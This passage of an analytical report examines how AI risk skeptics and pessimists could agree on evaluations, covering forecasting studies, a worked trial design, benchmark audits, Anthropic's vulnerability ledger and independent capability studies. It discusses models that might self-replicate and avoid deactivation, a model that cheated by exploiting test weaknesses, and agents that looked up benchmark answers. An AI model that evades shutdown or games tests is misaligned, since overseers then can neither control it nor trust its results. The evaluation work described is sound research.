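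By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the debate about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, reaches the same conclusion as the study, that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of cause and effect, not in their morals. Testing could therefore help somewhat, since it can provide evidence about a forecast but not about a moral value.

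### The question about METR

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. The best question for bringing the camps together asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a pessimist, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other.

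Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with the middle pair in their ranking, a skeptic and a pessimist they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (pessimist) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR reports the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

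Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would report the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, which is 1 point, or 4.6%, smaller than the present one. The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and got an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, so the reduction is about 5% by either method.

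An alarming finding would push this pair further apart, because Yael's risk estimate would rise by almost 8 points and Blake's by only 0.02. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

Evaluations can persuade people more than 5% of the way. The median skeptic said that an alarming finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That is a small change in percentage points, but it is a tenfold increase and would meet the standard of a skeptic changing a stated estimate. The survey question was about the fate of humanity by 2100, and a test can shift views on a narrower claim, such as whether a model can copy itself, much further.

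A confident skeptic also can't consistently expect a test to change their mind much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes the full 0.1%. If they thought a test was likely to raise their estimate above 1%, their current estimate would have to be higher.

The question is still open. In May 2026, METR found that AI agents could not make rogue deployments very hard to stop. This seems to fall short of the third ability, avoiding deactivation, though two people who had agreed to the question in 2023 might well disagree about whether it does.

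### Whose judgment counts

The study also shows how much a test's effect depends on who judges the result. One question was whether there would be a theoretical solution to aligning AI by 2030, as judged by experts whom the pessimists chose. If those experts said yes, the median pessimist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%.

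The most informative question for each camp was whether people like them would change their minds. Skeptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and pessimists wanted to know whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The answer about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement by about 10% in expectation, because most skeptics would ignore it.

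If the answer to a question about regulation was ambiguous, the researchers planned to have a panel of experienced forecasters decide, with each camp nominating half the panel. This was better than the plan for the catastrophe question, where researchers at Open Philanthropy would have judged whether AI was to blame. A skeptic could object that the foundation had also helped pick the pessimists.

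People were also poor at predicting what would change their estimates. Pessimists mostly said that new AI policies would barely change theirs, but several lowered them when governments began to pay attention. Asked what their estimate would be if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters, pessimists gave a median of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. Anyone who writes down a conclusion in advance should spend at least an hour thinking about it.

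### Joint statements, surveys and bets

In July 2025, people from both sides of a related dispute spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The participants included the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within about a decade, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect gradual change.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists points that proponents of both views accept. Among them are that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. So neither result would distinguish the two views.

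The two camps disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think a model could be excellent at repairing software in a test and still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between the test and the job but thinks it is smaller. It treats RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close companies are to automating AI research.

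The statement, which Asterisk magazine also published, states one conclusion in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view has failed if, within a decade, someone builds and deploys "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. For a pessimist, though, that evidence would arrive too late to be useful. Both teams said they were working together on measures that would distinguish their predictions earlier.

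The two camps may find it difficult to agree on a test. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team calls its main disagreement with the other side "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which the other side's reasons for thinking AI can't do something would no longer matter. If the team is right, the two views make similar predictions until shortly before it is too late to choose between them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. The 2023 study makes this obstacle less convincing, since its participants understood each other well enough and still disagreed.

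Other efforts have mapped opinion or looked for shared goals. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked various kinds of experts to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents could not reject all three, even if they expected less progress than the slow scenario described. A skeptic who had helped write the options would probably have caught this. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposed that benefiting from AI requires people to keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers to remain stable enough to make that possible. Both camps could endorse these aims without agreeing on any fact about today's models.

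Bets force people to be more precise. On the METR question, the median skeptic gave a 1% chance of an alarming finding and the median pessimist gave 25%. Suppose the skeptic agreed to pay the pessimist $10 if METR reported such a finding and to receive $1 if it didn't. The skeptic would expect to gain about 89 cents and the pessimist $1.75, so both should accept.

A bet on catastrophe itself is harder to arrange, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan solved this by paying $100 in advance to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. For Caplan this amounts to a loan at about 5.5% annual interest after inflation, so we can infer little from the terms about how low he thinks the risk is.

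No test of a frontier model that both camps designed and ran together seems to exist as of late 2026.

### A worked protocol

Suppose the two camps want to test whether a particular model lets novices complete a laboratory task that they could not complete with the internet alone. A 2026 trial also tested novices in a laboratory. The numbers below are invented.

The participants' task is to insert a gene into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria glow. They have five days and no laboratory training, and staff step in only for safety. The glow makes success easy to judge, and the judge doesn't know which participants used the model.

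The tester randomly assigns 200 people to use the model and the internet, and 200 to use the internet alone. Anyone who drops out counts as a failure.

A university laboratory that takes no money from AI developers runs the trial. Each camp can veto a proposed laboratory, and an arbiter approved by both camps settles later disputes.

The developer supplies the model without its safeguards so that testers can elicit its full capabilities. Pessimists nominate a team that spends six weeks writing prompts and a short training course, practicing on a different laboratory task from the one in the test. Skeptics check these materials for anything that reveals the real task and choose the reference material for the internet group.

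The camps agree that the model matters if it raises the success rate by more than 15 percentage points. The result is alarming if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is above 15 points, reassuring if it is all below, and inconclusive otherwise.

Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet alone. If the model gives no help, this design has about a 96% chance of producing a reassuring result. If the model raises the success rate to 50%, it has about a 91% chance of producing an alarming one. With only 100 people in each group, those chances would fall to about 75% and 65%. If the true effect is close to 15 points, the trial will almost always be inconclusive, and both camps should know that before they pay for it.

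The result would be alarming if 40 of the 200 people in the internet group and 100 of the 200 in the model group succeeded, a difference of 30 percentage points with an interval from about 21 to 39. It would be reassuring if only 46 people in the model group succeeded, a difference of 3 points with an interval from about −5 to 11.

Before the test, each side writes down how likely it thinks each result is, and how likely it would consider a broader claim after seeing that result. In this example, the claim is that the model would let many more people make a biological weapon. The skeptic initially puts the claim at 5% and the pessimist at 60%.

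| Result | Skeptic's chance of this result | Skeptic's new estimate | Pessimist's chance of this result | Pessimist's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10% | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| Inconclusive | 20% | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| Reassuring | 70% | 2% | 30% | 30% |

The arbiter can check these numbers before the trial. Each person's new estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, have to average out to their starting estimate. The skeptic's do (0.10 × 22% + 0.20 × 7% + 0.70 × 2% = 5%), and so do the pessimist's. A pessimist whose estimate would rise to 78% after an alarming result but stay at 60% after a reassuring one would fail this check, and would have to explain why the reassuring result wouldn't lower it.

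Both sides also agree publicly that if the result is alarming, the skeptic will stop arguing that chatbots give novices nothing a search engine doesn't, and if it is reassuring, the pessimist will stop citing this model as a reason for stricter biological safeguards.

An alarming result would move both estimates substantially but leave them about as far apart as before, 56 points instead of 55. A reassuring result would cut the gap to 28 points. The organizers should therefore judge success by whether people kept their commitments, not by whether the two estimates converged.

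### How agreements fail

The most common danger is that people accept the result but deny that it matters. One skeptic in the 2023 study, whom the researchers call James, explained in advance why he thought an alarming finding from METR might mean little. The model might barely have the three abilities, might not use them in the real world, or might use them without harming anyone. It might also be unable to improve itself, and people would probably respond to the finding by strengthening their safeguards.

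Because James gave his reasons early, a test designer could address several of them. The threshold could require the model to succeed in most attempts instead of one, and a separate test could measure self-improvement. But no test of a model can show how people would respond to the result. A skeptic whose argument depends mainly on that response should say so before the test, because the camps are then disagreeing about what governments and companies would do.

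A test can also become obsolete before it settles anything. In about a year, models went from failing all of AISI's hardest hacking exercises to succeeding on most attempts. If the camps take six months to negotiate an agreement, the test could easily be obsolete by the time they finish. They can guard against this by agreeing on a harder replacement at the start and by running a small pilot. In the bacteria example, if 90% of the internet group succeeded in the pilot, the model could not add 15 points however good it was, and the camps would need a harder task.

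Sometimes the camps should abandon a proposed test because its result would not change either side's view. In the 2023 study, six of the short-term questions would not have changed the estimate of the median person in either camp. One asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing goals such as acquiring resources. Another asked whether the US government would require testing before release. Finding this out took ten minutes per person, while researchers could have spent years on the demonstrations.

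Finally, an agreement commits only the people who sign it. Disagreement within each camp was large even among 22 volunteers. Blake would hardly react to a finding that would make the median skeptic ten times as worried. Some pessimists thought that an alarming finding from METR would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time. Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations* discusses researchers who have often already taken opposing positions in public. They have the most to lose by conceding, but their concessions would also influence others the most. If Narayanan signed a protocol and later accepted an alarming result, some of his readers might follow him, but David Sacks would have no obligation to accept it.

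## Publishing tools and methods so that others can check

An agreed test commits only the people who signed the agreement, but anyone can check a test if the tester publishes enough about it. A reader who distrusts the tester can inspect the test's code, its tasks and scoring rules, and the transcripts of the model's attempts, and can run the test again to check the result.

| What the tester publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still can't see |
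|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether it has bugs, or settings that favor one result | Whether the tester ran this version |
| Tasks and scoring rules | Whether the tasks measure the ability in question, and whether the scoring rejects good answers | How the model did |
| Transcripts | Whether the model solved the task, cheated or had help | Attempts that the tester left out |
| Everything needed for a rerun | Whether the same result comes up again | Why the results differ, if they do |

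Rerunning a test is the strongest check, because the other checks rely on the tester having published what it really used. It is also the most expensive, and outsiders can't rerun tests of a model that the developer keeps private.

### Shared tools and reporting standards

AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing language models. To build a test, an evaluator supplies the tasks, a method for the model to attempt them, a scorer that marks the results, and a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can work. The license lets anyone use and change the code. By August 2025 people had made 286 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software. This suggests wide interest, though few of those people will have looked for bugs.

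METR wrote Hawk because Inspect alone isn't enough to run hundreds of long tests. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes it as a platform for running Inspect tests on rented cloud computers. The evaluator lists the tasks, agents and models in one settings file. Hawk then starts the isolated machines, saves the records and stores the results where colleagues can browse them. It can also scan the transcripts of finished tests, which helps when there are too many to read. METR released Hawk as open source in 2026, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

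Shared software makes it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's work, but a bug in Inspect could mislead METR and AISI in the same way. METR itself uses lightly modified versions of Inspect, while people who install Hawk in the usual way get the standard version. METR considers the standard version fine for normal use, but anyone who wants to match its setup exactly has to install from the source code.

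Skeptics have built tools too. At Princeton University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan helped create a public ranking of AI agents, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and shared all the transcripts. Using language models to search the transcripts, they found that some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, which scores alone would not have shown.

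These tools don't help a reader judge a test that a developer ran in private and described in a paragraph of its safety report. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is meant for that case. It covers chemical and biological tests and lists what developers should report: how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group scored, and how they interpret the result. An outsider can go through a safety report item by item and mark what is missing, which makes a poor test easier to recognize. OpenAI's report of its biology results for o3 would have fallen short on interpretation, because the company never explained why expert-level scores left the model below its threshold.

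Not everyone has the means to use free software, either. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint tests by the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for one test, but there is no record of it running a model. Most people who want to check a result have the same resources as Kenya's institute or fewer.

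### Mistakes that came to light

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes and that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

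In March METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and corrected its figures, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce 320 minutes to 256. If time horizons double every 89 days, that is about a month of progress, so the trend held. The direction of the correction matters more here, because skeptics suspect METR of wanting alarming numbers and it made its own less alarming.

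How METR scored cheating made a much larger difference. In June it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in some attempts, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress on METR's own trend. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

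A reader who saw only 11.3 or only 270 would badly misjudge how much METR knew. With all three numbers, a skeptic and a pessimist can at least see that they disagree about scoring and not about what the model did. The skeptic can say that a model that cheats hasn't done the work, and the pessimist can answer that finding a way around the rules is also an ability, and a worrying one.

Audits of two widely used benchmarks found problems that were just as serious:

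- **SWE-bench Verified**, the set of software repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.
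- **FrontierMath**, the mathematics test that OpenAI paid for. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI published a corrected version. The update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

Faulty tests can distort comparisons between models as well as their scores. A model that wrote good code every time might still fail up to 16% of SWE-bench Verified, for a score as low as 84%, while a model that remembered the expected answers might pass those tasks. NIST's scores of 74% for DeepSeek V4 and 81% for GPT-5.5 are both close to 84%, so the faulty tests may help explain why the two models looked closer on this benchmark than on NIST's private one.

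The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, so anyone could have found its faults, but almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the ones in FrontierMath. About 19 months passed between FrontierMath's announcement and its corrected version.

### What testers can't publish

Epoch kept its problems private because published answers end up in training data, and Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to attack known flaws in Linux. They therefore put more weight on previously unknown flaws, which can't have been in the training data.

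Few tests can use undiscovered facts, so most evaluators keep some questions secret instead. AISI wrote private sets of open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 items. To let others check the questions without invalidating the score, a tester could publish a few sample tasks, let one reviewer from each side inspect the rest, and release the whole set once it is too easy for current models.

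If a tester publishes a scenario that tests whether a model will blackmail someone, later models may recognize it as a test and behave well. Publishing the details of a test that measures a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

Even when a test's full details are published, a rerun that finds less than the original is weak evidence against it. AISI compared agents on SWE-bench in late 2024 and found that the best supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic setup. A skeptic who spends an afternoon rerunning a hacking test and gets nothing may only have built a worse agent. A successful rerun, however, removes the skeptic's doubt even if it took little effort.

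### Results that anyone can verify

Some results are hard to produce but easy to check, so it hardly matters who produced them. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Lean is a programming language that lets a mathematician or a model write a proof so that a small program can check every step. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI published the manuscripts on October 6, 2026, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

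A reader who checks one of the Lean proofs has to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what the English version claims, but doesn't have to trust OpenAI. The proof shows only that the theorem is true, not how many problems the model failed, how much people helped it, or what each attempt cost. A reader would need those facts to judge how capable the model is.

Anthropic has similarly published cryptographic attacks found with Mythos Preview. They target a weakened version of the AES encryption standard and a digital signature scheme called HAWK (unrelated to METR's software of the same name). Any competent cryptographer can check whether the attacks work.

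A standard tool can automatically confirm software flaws that corrupt a computer's memory. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 such flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, reported to Firefox's makers were real. No tool can do the same for a logic error, such as a login page that lets in someone it shouldn't, because a person has to decide what the software was supposed to do.

### Whether Anthropic opened its commitments

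Anthropic used hash commitments for unrepaired flaws when it launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Such a commitment relies on a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, or write a different document that gives the same code.

Anthropic's launch post included 15 hashes of documents about flaws and attacks, including two on web browsers and one that bypassed a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash alone proves very little, since the files "could be empty". A copy of the post dated July 17 still listed all 15 hashes. Some of the deadlines had probably not passed by then, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has released any of the documents since.

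Anthropic has published the documents behind many of its later hashes. In May it started a public ledger with a hash for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, and by November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries. When the time limit on a flaw runs out, Anthropic publishes a record with the description and the steps for reproducing it. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how a reader can download the record, calculate its hash and compare the two. These records are different documents from the ones behind the April hashes, so publishing one does not fulfill a promise made in April, even if the flaw is the same.

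Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has checked the ledger repeatedly. In June he found that it showed only 27 repaired flaws and hadn't changed since its launch. The entries for ten others were still closed after Anthropic's 90-day limit, according to *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). The only catalogued flaw in the launch post, which was in the FreeBSD operating system, was missing. Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, and the FreeBSD flaw is now on its dashboard.

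Garrity still thought the numbers did not add up. He wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard listed 421 flaws as repaired, while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 entries, more than it had shown to be repaired. In November it lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reported flaws were duplicates.

The ledger's commitment dates are weak proof because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash. A careful reader would rely only on the date the hash appeared in public, preferably as shown in a copy that someone else saved.

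The ledger improves on the 15 hashes in one respect. Anthropic doesn't remove hashes from it, so readers can count the withdrawn entries. But if a flaw was withdrawn before its record was public, readers never learn what was wrong with it. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, about five times the number of ledger entries, and the candidates not in the ledger have no hash.

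### What a skeptic can now accept

In April, Davi Ottenheimer complained on flyingpenguin that Anthropic's 244-page safety report never used the word "thousands" about flaws. Seven months later, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed the number of flaws, a breakdown by severity and a true-positive rate. How far readers must take these figures on trust depends on who produced them.

| Anthropic's figure on November 2 | Who decided it |
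|---|---|
| 5,087 flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | Anthropic, with outside firms checking 1,862 of them |
| 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings were real | Security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| 629 flaws repaired | The software's maintainers |

The repairs require the least trust, because maintainers have no reason to fix imaginary flaws and anyone can inspect the fixes. K.S., the reader of Schneier's blog who looked for a surge of repairs in April and saw none, would now find them. Even a skeptic who distrusts Anthropic should accept that its models found hundreds of real flaws in widely used software.

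The 94.2% figure is the nearest thing yet to the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie asked for. It is encouraging, but it covers a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic puts the ones it thinks most serious first. It also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and ones that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the file-transfer tool curl, got worse results from Mythos. Of its five findings, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. Five findings are too few to estimate the overall rate well.

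The claim about severity has held up least well. Anthropic says that the firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating 88% of the time, but in its own table they agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% critical or high and maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't know about. That may be true, but the maintainers know the software best, and the launch claim was about thousands of serious flaws.

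Garrity's view suggests how far this kind of evidence can move a critic. He called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws but complained that Anthropic's data did not reconcile, and he could reach both conclusions without trusting the company.

But openness also gives critics material to use against the tester. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed that people had checked 198 of the severity ratings, Tom's Hardware put the number in a headline calling Mythos a sales pitch. Transformer reported that David Sacks did much the same with AISI's published criticism of tests for scheming, although the paper said that its criticisms didn't apply to every study and credited a 2024 experiment with having a strong control condition. A tester who expects this treatment has a reason to publish less. Readers can discourage that by giving a claim more weight when its weak points are disclosed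 than when they are hidden.

### What a pessimist still has to take on trust

Published methods help pessimists less than they help optimists, because pessimists usually complain about what the tester didn't try. A pessimist can use the code and transcripts to see that the testing was weak, but not to confirm that it found everything.

If the model is public, outsiders can reduce the remaining doubt by testing it more thoroughly. The pessimist in an earlier example still thought a system was 39% likely to be dangerous after a trusted tester found nothing. Suppose the tester then publishes its methods, and three outside teams try to improve on them. Each team would have a 40% chance of finding the dangerous ability if it existed, and none could fake a success because others would check it. If all three fail, the pessimist's estimate falls to about 12%.

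This works only if the teams try different things. Three teams that run the tester's code with the tester's prompts will mostly miss whatever the tester missed, so the pessimist should stay close to 39%.

Outside checking also can't happen for the models that worry pessimists most. OpenAI had closed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack even to its own researchers, so an outsider with Inspect, Hawk and unlimited money still couldn't have tested it. For such a model, the most a developer can offer in public is to publish a hash of the test plan, scoring rules and threshold before the test, then reveal the originals afterwards. That would stop the developer from moving the threshold once it knew the score, but it wouldn't show whether the score was true, so pessimists would still need someone they trust inside the company.

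## Independent studies of AI capability and how each camp received them

Outsiders can experiment on a commercially available model with little or no help from its developer. Five of the most disputed studies tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, speeds up programmers, can do research by itself, finds software flaws that smaller models miss, and reasons reliably. All five included findings that skeptics could cite, so they mostly show how pessimists and AI sellers respond to unwelcome evidence.

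### Novices in a biology laboratory

The earliest studies of whether chatbots help people make biological weapons tested plans on paper. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan an attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Days later OpenAI published a study that gave research tasks about making a biological threat to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. GPT-4 improved the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Gary Marcus, who usually complains that people overrate AI, found the study worrying because he thought OpenAI's strict correction for making many comparisons at once had hidden a real effect.

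In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how AI affects novices' laboratory work. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

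The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

Other measures favored AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. More people in the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because participants had to pass one step to reach the next.

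The result surprised people because AI had done so well on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which leading virologists averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, called this trial and another from the same month the most rigorous attempts yet to bring evidence to the debate.

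The trial's two senior authors drew different lessons from it. Joe Torres told Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background, since the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial while at METR, said nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded.

A skeptic can add that heavy users of the models did no better than light users, and that both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A pessimist can reply that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, so many of them probably used the models poorly. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more than novices.

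So few people succeeded in Active Site's trial that chance could easily have reversed the main result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledged that one or two lucky participants could change it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

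Suppose a pessimist thought there was a 60% chance that the models tripled the odds and a 40% chance that they had no effect. The trial's failure to find a significant difference should lower that 60% to about 30%. If the pessimist had expected a doubling instead, it should fall only to about 50%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against dramatic help from the models of mid-2025 and weak evidence against modest help, so a skeptic and a pessimist can both cite it without misrepresenting it.

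A pessimist could also question the trial's funding, though its safeguards make it hard to see how a funder could have steered the result. One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, and staff from six developers helped with the trial's design or operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its analysis plan before learning who had used AI. An outside statistician assigned the groups using random numbers that the US government publishes.

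In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues measured how the trial changed people's minds. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
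| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 predictions | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole drop.

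They also said that an alarming result in a later trial, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and only 5% without it, would raise the median estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. Few people in the dispute over AI risk have committed themselves this precisely before seeing a result.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

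Skeptics liked this result, and they have good reason to give it weight, since it goes against METR's supposed interest in alarm.

The gap between the programmers' perceived and actual speed has proved more useful than the 19% slowdown itself, because it casts doubt on surveys. When Anthropic reported in late 2025 that heavy users on its staff gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had about doubled their productivity, doubters pointed out that METR's programmers had felt faster too. METR made a similar point about a reassuring survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The trial supports the doubters more directly than it supports METR's criticism, because if people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, a survey in which they report little help is, if anything, more reassuring.

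Critics objected that many of the programmers had little practice with the main tool, a code editor called Cursor, and that one who reportedly knew such tools well had worked 38% faster. The objection was fair, and Becker and colleagues had examined inexperience with Cursor as one of 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown. This inexperience limits what the trial shows about skilled users of AI, but it doesn't explain why the programmers misjudged their own speed.

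An earlier trial had found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Google sells AI coding tools, so the result suited the researchers' employer. Both trials can be right, because a programmer who has known a project for years has less to learn from an AI tool than someone given a task chosen for an experiment.

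METR repeated its experiment with newer tools and more programmers, and reported in February 2026 that those returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. The margin of error for both estimates included zero. METR warned that the data were unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and had kept some tasks out of the trial. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier.

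### Agents that did the engineering and failed the research

Forecasts of very fast AI progress often assume that AI will soon do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. One of each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

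The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute called the experiments "bizarre". The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak tests. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent. An AI reviewer that the team had supplied never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

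But the agents did the engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, and needed a person to fix only one software fault. Before the experiment, the team surveyed 12 of its coauthors. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The median coauthor gave the agents a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper. The group therefore roughly expected the failure but was surprised by the engineering, which is the part that should worry a pessimist.

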